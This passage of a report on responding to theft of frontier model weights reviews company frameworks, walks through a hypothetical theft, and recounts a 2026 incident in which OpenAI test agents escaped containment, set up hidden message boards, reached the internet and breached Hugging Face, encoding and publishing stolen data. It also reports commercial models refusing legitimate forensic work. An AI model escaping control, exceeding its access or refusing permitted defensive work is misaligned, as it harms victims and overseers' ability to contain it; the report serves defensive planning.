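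OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, comes closer to incident response. OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents. Response teams investigate and contain incidents, and access to unreleased weights can require approval from several people. The document doesn't name a role that may halt training. A weight theft could fall under both plans, because it is a cybersecurity incident with consequences for safety. OpenAI would then need a rule about which plan's leader takes charge, and the unpublished plans may well include one. OpenAI said in survey answers published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that its formal plans include escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations across several departments.

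At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about development and deployment based on the company's risk assessments. The governance commitments in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, no longer include a promise to prepare procedures and exercises for a security incident involving weights. Anthropic may still be making these preparations. It has said that its separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers how it protects weights and responds to safety incidents.

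Google DeepMind added a governance section to version 3.1 of its safety framework, published in April 2026. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the section thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The Future of Life Institute had found no information about a company framework for reporting serious incidents.

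Other companies' policies, which METR compared in December 2025, contain some useful pieces:

- NVIDIA has separate risk management teams with the authority to intervene in development timelines. This is the closest match to an incident commander who can pause a run.
- xAI may temporarily shut a system down completely if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. It may also notify law enforcement of an imminent threat. The passages METR quotes don't specify who at xAI would decide either.
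- G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, has a governance board of four executives that reviews escalation decisions and develops an incident response plan for breaches of its framework.
- Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision on whether products are safe to release to its chief scientist, so one named person holds it.

Eight of the 12 policies set conditions for halting development, mostly for when a model's capabilities exceed what the company's safeguards can handle. A theft could be evidence that security was inadequate, and so might lead to a halt, but only after a review that takes days or weeks.

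Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to define who is responsible for managing the response to serious incidents, and to separate that job from overseeing the response and checking that it works. A developer could meet this commitment by naming one executive, without deciding who may disconnect systems at night. Companies have good reasons not to publish that level of detail, since an intruder could use it to work out whom to distract. But without it, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has settled these questions or only mentioned them in a plan.

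### Saturday, 02:10

A hypothetical case shows how the table would work. A developer is training a high-tier model on 100,000 rented accelerators. At 02:10 on a Saturday, its monitoring flags a service account (an account used by software) for reading the newest checkpoint. The account has valid credentials and belongs to a tool that spot-checks checkpoints and normally reads less than 0.2 TB a night. Because the logs arrive a few minutes late, the account has already read 0.5 TB of the 2 TB of weights. Software suspends the account, blocks outbound connections from the machines it was using, saves the logs and starts looking for a job that would explain the read.

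**After 10 minutes**, at 02:20, the software has found no such job. The on-call responder declares an incident, writes down the time and cuts the whole cluster's outbound connections. She then calls the cloud provider's emergency engineer to ask for traffic records. Before calling the incident commander, she checks who controls the service account. The commander on duty this weekend is one of three people who can issue its credentials, so she calls the deputy instead. She doesn't pause the run, because that isn't her decision and the storage log is the only evidence of a theft so far.

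**After one hour**, at 03:10, the provider's records show that 0.3 TB went to an unfamiliar address before the software blocked the route. A second system now points to theft, and under the earlier cost calculation that is enough to justify a pause even with connections blocked. The deputy commander has the run save a last checkpoint to new storage with new accounts, then pauses the run until 09:10. He suspends all access for the three people who can issue the credentials, two of whom are senior researchers, and brings in human resources and a lawyer. The head of legal calls the agency named in the plan and asks the company that hosts the unfamiliar address to freeze the account behind it.

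The head of training, now awake, objects that the run is already behind schedule. The table gives him no power to overrule the deputy commander, but he can appeal to the chief executive. She listens to both of them at 03:50 and upholds the pause.

**After six hours**, at 08:10, the outbound block is still complete. The deputy commander renewed it at 06:20 because nobody had yet checked whether the intruder could edit the list of approved destinations. Investigators have established that the service account could read files but not change them, and they have found no sign of tampering. The chief executive has an hour left to extend the pause, but she ends it early on condition that new checkpoints keep going to the fresh storage. Training restarts at 08:40, after five and a half hours and a loss of $1.65 million.

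**After 24 hours**, early on Sunday, the three suspensions are about to expire. The logs give no reason to suspect the two researchers, so the head of security restores their access. The original commander had left the credentials in a shared configuration file. This looks like carelessness, but investigators can't yet rule out something worse, so the head of security follows the lawyer's advice and renews the commander's suspension for another day.

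The investigators also report that on each of ten earlier nights, the same account read 0.15 TB when the tool had no work scheduled, and similar amounts left the network. Each read stayed below the alert threshold. With Saturday's 0.3 TB, the thief has 1.8 TB. The parts come from different checkpoints, but these may be similar enough for the thief to combine into a working model. The head of legal updates the agency, and the chief executive approves warnings to the organisations that the model could most easily be used against. The company keeps its public model online because the thief hasn't touched it.

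**After 72 hours**, on Tuesday, the investigators have copied the evidence they need, and the head of security approves wiping the machines that the account used. Lawyers are sending the legally required reports, using the times the responder wrote down. The emergency powers have lapsed or are no longer needed. The company's managers use the normal approval process to make two changes permanent, keeping checkpoints in separate storage and letting fewer accounts read them. The deputy commander records that part of a model left the network and that the company will respond as if the whole model had been taken.

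The thief obtained 1.8 TB, including 1.5 TB before Saturday. There had been no alert by then, so nobody had a decision to make. Faster decisions on Saturday night could have saved at most the other 0.3 TB. The decisions people did make kept the thief from getting the last 0.2 TB and every later, better checkpoint.

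## What have real intrusions and exercises shown?

The most detailed public test of incident response in AI infrastructure came in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the test's answers. According to the company's later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem to be connected with the test. The incident was not a theft of frontier weights, but the responders faced a fast intruder over a weekend without knowing who was behind it, as they might in a weight theft.

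These are the main dates, from the two companies' accounts:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees test agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to similar activity, and the test continues |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
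| 9–13 July | The agents carry out the actions that Hugging Face later reconstructs |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

### How the response went

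Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that a language model was sorting the company's security alerts and that links between several of them exposed the intruder. A later timeline, summarized by the IT company noze in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), adds that several security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but Hugging Face did not raise their priority or connect them while the attack was under way. The two accounts can both be true if the system connected the alerts late.

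The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. The last action the company recovered was on Monday afternoon, after its security team had cut off network access. By noze's daily figures, about two thirds of the roughly 17,600 actions fell on the Saturday and Sunday. Two days is long enough to copy 2 TB of weights even at 100 Mbit/s. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its weekend cover had been weaker.

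Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the attacking agents had done. Its agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. It had no manual analysis for comparison, but the estimate is plausible for a log of that size.

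Some of the best evidence came from logs that the team retrieved, while stopping the attack, from an outside machine the agents had been using as a base. A developer can't count on getting such logs, because a more careful thief would delete them or keep them out of reach. The developer's own records of reads and outbound traffic have to be good enough without them.

Even with the logs, the exposed credentials were hard to find. The agents had encoded much of the data they took, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, according to noze. Analysts found the rest after they worked out the encoding. Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials it knew about and began replacing others as a precaution. That was the right decision given how little a first search can find. Replacing only the credentials found by the simple search would have left three quarters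 of the exposed ones working.

The rest of the clean-up followed the standard stages. Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used to get in, removed the agents from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, lists the mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked, along with "immutable infrastructure", in which staff replace a machine with a clean one instead of repairing it.

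Checking for alterations took longer. On 16 July Hugging Face reported that its published software was clean. By 27 July it had confirmed that the agents had been able to write to its source code, although its review found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working copies of the code). In August OpenAI reported that its agents had changed a private code repository and opened a draft proposal there. The draft never reached released software, and its branch no longer exists. Both accounts may be accurate, because a search of existing branches won't find a deleted one. Anyone checking weights for tampering should likewise examine the history of writes to checkpoint storage as well as the remaining files.

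Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after the intruder's last recorded action. It advised users to replace their access tokens, and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement and was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data. Eleven days later it could answer that question in detail. The early notice was still useful because users could protect their accounts without waiting for the full investigation.

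### The first account of the attacker was incomplete

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face correctly described the intruder as a system of autonomous AI agents. Responders can often recognise an AI attacker from its behaviour. The Cloud Security Alliance lists several signs, including many actions running in parallel, repeated actions and invented details left in logs. But behaviour doesn't reveal who is running the agents. Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model was involved, and suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. Axios reported in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* that the company had still not publicly attributed the attack as of 20 July.

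On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had been responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, so both suggestions were wrong. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test, but nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI hadn't known either. After reading about the intrusion, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security team to some of the agents' activity, and on 20 July the team found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same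 incident.

OpenAI's first account also needed correcting. OpenAI described the second model as "pre-release", but explained a week later that the model was an internal prototype never meant for release. The company said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but gave no date. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the date mattered for judging whether OpenAI could monitor its agents. The relevant alert turned out to have come six days after the last action against Hugging Face.

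Responders to a weight theft should expect the same kind of revision. It would help to date each entry in the incident record and to keep separate columns for what the logs show, what the team infers and what nobody knows yet. Most early steps don't depend on the team's inferences. Hugging Face, for example, cut off the agents and replaced its credentials without knowing whose agents they were.

The intruder's identity matters more once a copy of the weights has left the developer's systems. If another AI company's agents took it, that company would probably agree to delete the copy and search its own systems for more, unlike an intelligence service. But even a cooperative company might not be able to undo the damage. OpenAI reports that its agents placed some of the private data they took in public datasets, where other people could have found it. If agents did this with model weights, they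 could publish a model without anyone deciding to.

Outsiders have checked only part of this history. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises by two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the alert of 19 July or most of OpenAI's response. The public has to rely largely on the companies' own accounts of the response, though OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate its key findings.

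### When an AI tool refuses forensic work

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models running on their providers' servers, but safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

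The refusals aren't surprising, because a responder who asks what a malicious program does may send exactly the same text as an attacker who wants to improve it, and a model given only the text can't tell them apart. Hugging Face advised other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and vetting a capable model that they can run themselves. It did not argue for removing the safeguards.

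Providers can also solve part of the problem by checking who is asking. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models for security work. Anthropic already had a similar programme with a single level of access. In October it introduced three levels, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). One, Defense Access, explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, and individuals such as independent researchers can apply for it. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic made the change because of Hugging Face's experience, but the new level covers the kind of work that its models had refused.

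A developer should apply for such access now to avoid waiting for approval during an intrusion. It should still keep a model it can run itself ready, because using a commercial model means sending evidence to another company. In a weight theft, that evidence could include encryption keys, maps of checkpoint storage or memory images that contain part of the model. Hugging Face said a second benefit of GLM-5.2 was that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company's environment.

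If an AI developer's own model may have taken part in an incident, the developer should analyze it with a model from a different family. That model needs to run on machines outside the training environment, because the training environment may be disconnected or under an intruder's control. A US developer that plans to use an open-weight model should also check the law, since Axios reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

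The team should check that the model does the task well, not only that it starts. For example, they could give it logs from an old incident that contain a known number of stolen credentials and count how many it finds. Logs also contain text the intruder wrote, which could include instructions for the model reading them. The model should therefore not be able to change systems, and a person should check its important conclusions against the original records.

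### Lessons have to arrive before the restart

The SANS cycle leaves lessons learned until after recovery, while NIST's Revision 3 has organisations share them during the response. OpenAI's handling of its agents in the weeks before the intrusion is a good argument for NIST's timing.

In late May an internal OpenAI team saw agents using a shared software service as a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were doing something similar, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The service crashed on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days they blocked the known routes, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had built a new message board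 and found another way onto the internet.

The responders had repaired the flaws but hadn't dealt with the agents' tendency to look for new ones. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or what it meant that agents were communicating. A review meeting two weeks after the repairs might have uncovered the May observation, but it would have been on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

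NIST's order would not have been enough by itself. The most useful fact was six weeks old and belonged to another team, so somebody had to go and look for it. A playbook can make this happen in three steps:

1. When an incident starts, one person searches the past six months of alerts and incident records for the same systems, and asks the teams that use them what they have seen.
2. During the response, that person keeps a list of lessons, each with an owner and a deadline. A lesson about how the intruder got in goes to the owners of similar systems the same day.
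3. Before anything restarts, the incident commander goes through the list and marks what has to be finished first. For a training run, this might include the move to fresh checkpoint storage.

The final meeting is still worth holding, because some lessons take weeks to find. OpenAI spent part of the summer reviewing millions of records of its models' behaviour, which responders could not have done over a weekend, and found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased during training. The meeting is also the time to ask why an earlier warning didn't lead to action, because people are less tired and can see the whole sequence of events.

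OpenAI now plans triggers based on severity, designated teams for incidents involving misaligned behaviour, and clearer authority to pause activity or isolate systems. It also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but OpenAI ran the test after it knew what to look for. It did not report how many false alarms the same monitoring would have produced, which matters if staff are expected to respond to alerts at night.

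Companies can also learn from each other's incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It encouraged other laboratories to do the same. If OpenAI had waited to disclose until its full report in late August, Anthropic might have started its review more than a month later.

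### Few exercises on weight theft are public

Real incidents are too rare and too varied to be the only way to learn, so organisations also practise. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident and decide what they would do. In a drill, they carry out the steps on real or copied systems while someone times them.

The JCDC, CISA's partnership with industry, ran two tabletop exercises on AI incidents in 2024. In the first, held in June at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours responding to a simulated attack on a system that used AI. The second, held in September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, concerned an AI system in financial services. Both helped shape the JCDC playbook of January 2025, so their main published result is advice on sharing information.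 CISA did not publish response times, and neither scenario, as CISA described it, centred on stolen weights.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Wasil, Smith, Katzke and colleagues, is an early analysis that covers weight theft. It examines how well the US federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three kinds of emergency: a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model, a model escapes human control, or someone uses a public model to develop biological weapons. This was a study on paper, so nobody had to make decisions under time pressure, but it addresses the right question about theft, which is what a government would do after learning of one.

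Authorities could now learn of certain thefts through reporting rules in California, New York and the EU. The July intrusion also makes the scenarios harder to separate. Escaped agents stole credentials and private data from another company, and for several days the victim couldn't tell whether it was dealing with a criminal, a state or an accident. An exercise written today should leave the players equally unsure at the start.

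Very little else is public. RAND's study relied on interviews instead of an exercise. Anthropic no longer promises in its policy to run exercises for an incident involving weights, and no developer appears to have published the results of a weight theft drill. Developers may be running such drills privately, and they have good reason to keep the details from attackers. They could still publish a few totals, such as how many drills they held and how often responders met their targets.

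### What a drill should measure

A drill is most useful when it measures times that the developer can compare with how long a theft takes. OpenAI's response in July shows why a drill should measure how long it takes to list every copy of a model. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving the prototype's family of models and locking down the weights. On 29 July they found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. OpenAI also says that all training and use of the prototype ended on 25 July, two days after the reported shutdown, but doesn't explain how the dates fit together. A drill should therefore keep the clock running until somebody has confirmed the reported result.

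| Measure | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Time to list all copies of a model | Pick a model without warning, then compare the team's list with a separate scan of storage and count what is missing |
| Time to reach someone able to stop a run | Page the person on duty on a Sunday night, and have one deputy not answer |
| Time from the order to stop until the run has stopped | Use a small test run, and check the machines themselves |
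| Time from the first unusual read to a person seeing it | Have a test account read a decoy checkpoint outside its normal hours |
| Time to cut outbound connections | Start a transfer of the decoy and note when the last byte leaves |
| Share of exposed credentials replaced | Plant 20 harmless credentials in encoded logs and count how many the team finds |
| Time to get useful analysis from the backup AI model | Disconnect the commercial models and supply the logs of an old incident |

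The decoy can be a file of random numbers as large as the real weights, so a mistake in the drill can't leak the model.

The amount of data that would have left matters more than any one of these times, and it depends on several of them added together. Suppose a person sees the alert after four minutes, takes six to understand it and needs another three to cut the connection. In those 13 minutes, a thief with a 10 Gbit/s connection copies about 975 GB. That is just under half of a 2 TB model, so the team has probably saved it, but the thief would already have a full copy of a version compressed to 0.5 TB. The team can use these results to decide where to spend money. Training people to read alerts faster might save two minutes, whereas letting software cut the connection could save nearly all 13.

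Average response times can hide the one slow response a thief needs. If staff reach someone who can stop a run in four minutes in nine drills, but take 90 minutes in the tenth, the average is under 13 minutes. The developer should look at the slowest result and find out what went wrong, such as a silenced phone or an out-of-date rota. Drills should also take place at night and on weekends, in proportion to the hours when the office is empty. Otherwise, the results will come mostly from the times when responding is easiest.

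OpenAI is developing software that would automatically end a test if the staff it pages don't respond within a short period. A developer that adopts a similar safeguard for suspected weight theft should check that it works by having everyone on the rota ignore a page.

Unannounced drills can lead responders to treat a real alert casually because they suspect it is practice, and an intruder who knows the schedule could strike during a drill. Someone who isn't taking part should keep a list of every action planned for the drill and check each alert against it as it comes in. If an alert matches no action on the list, that person ends the drill and tells the responders that the alert is real.
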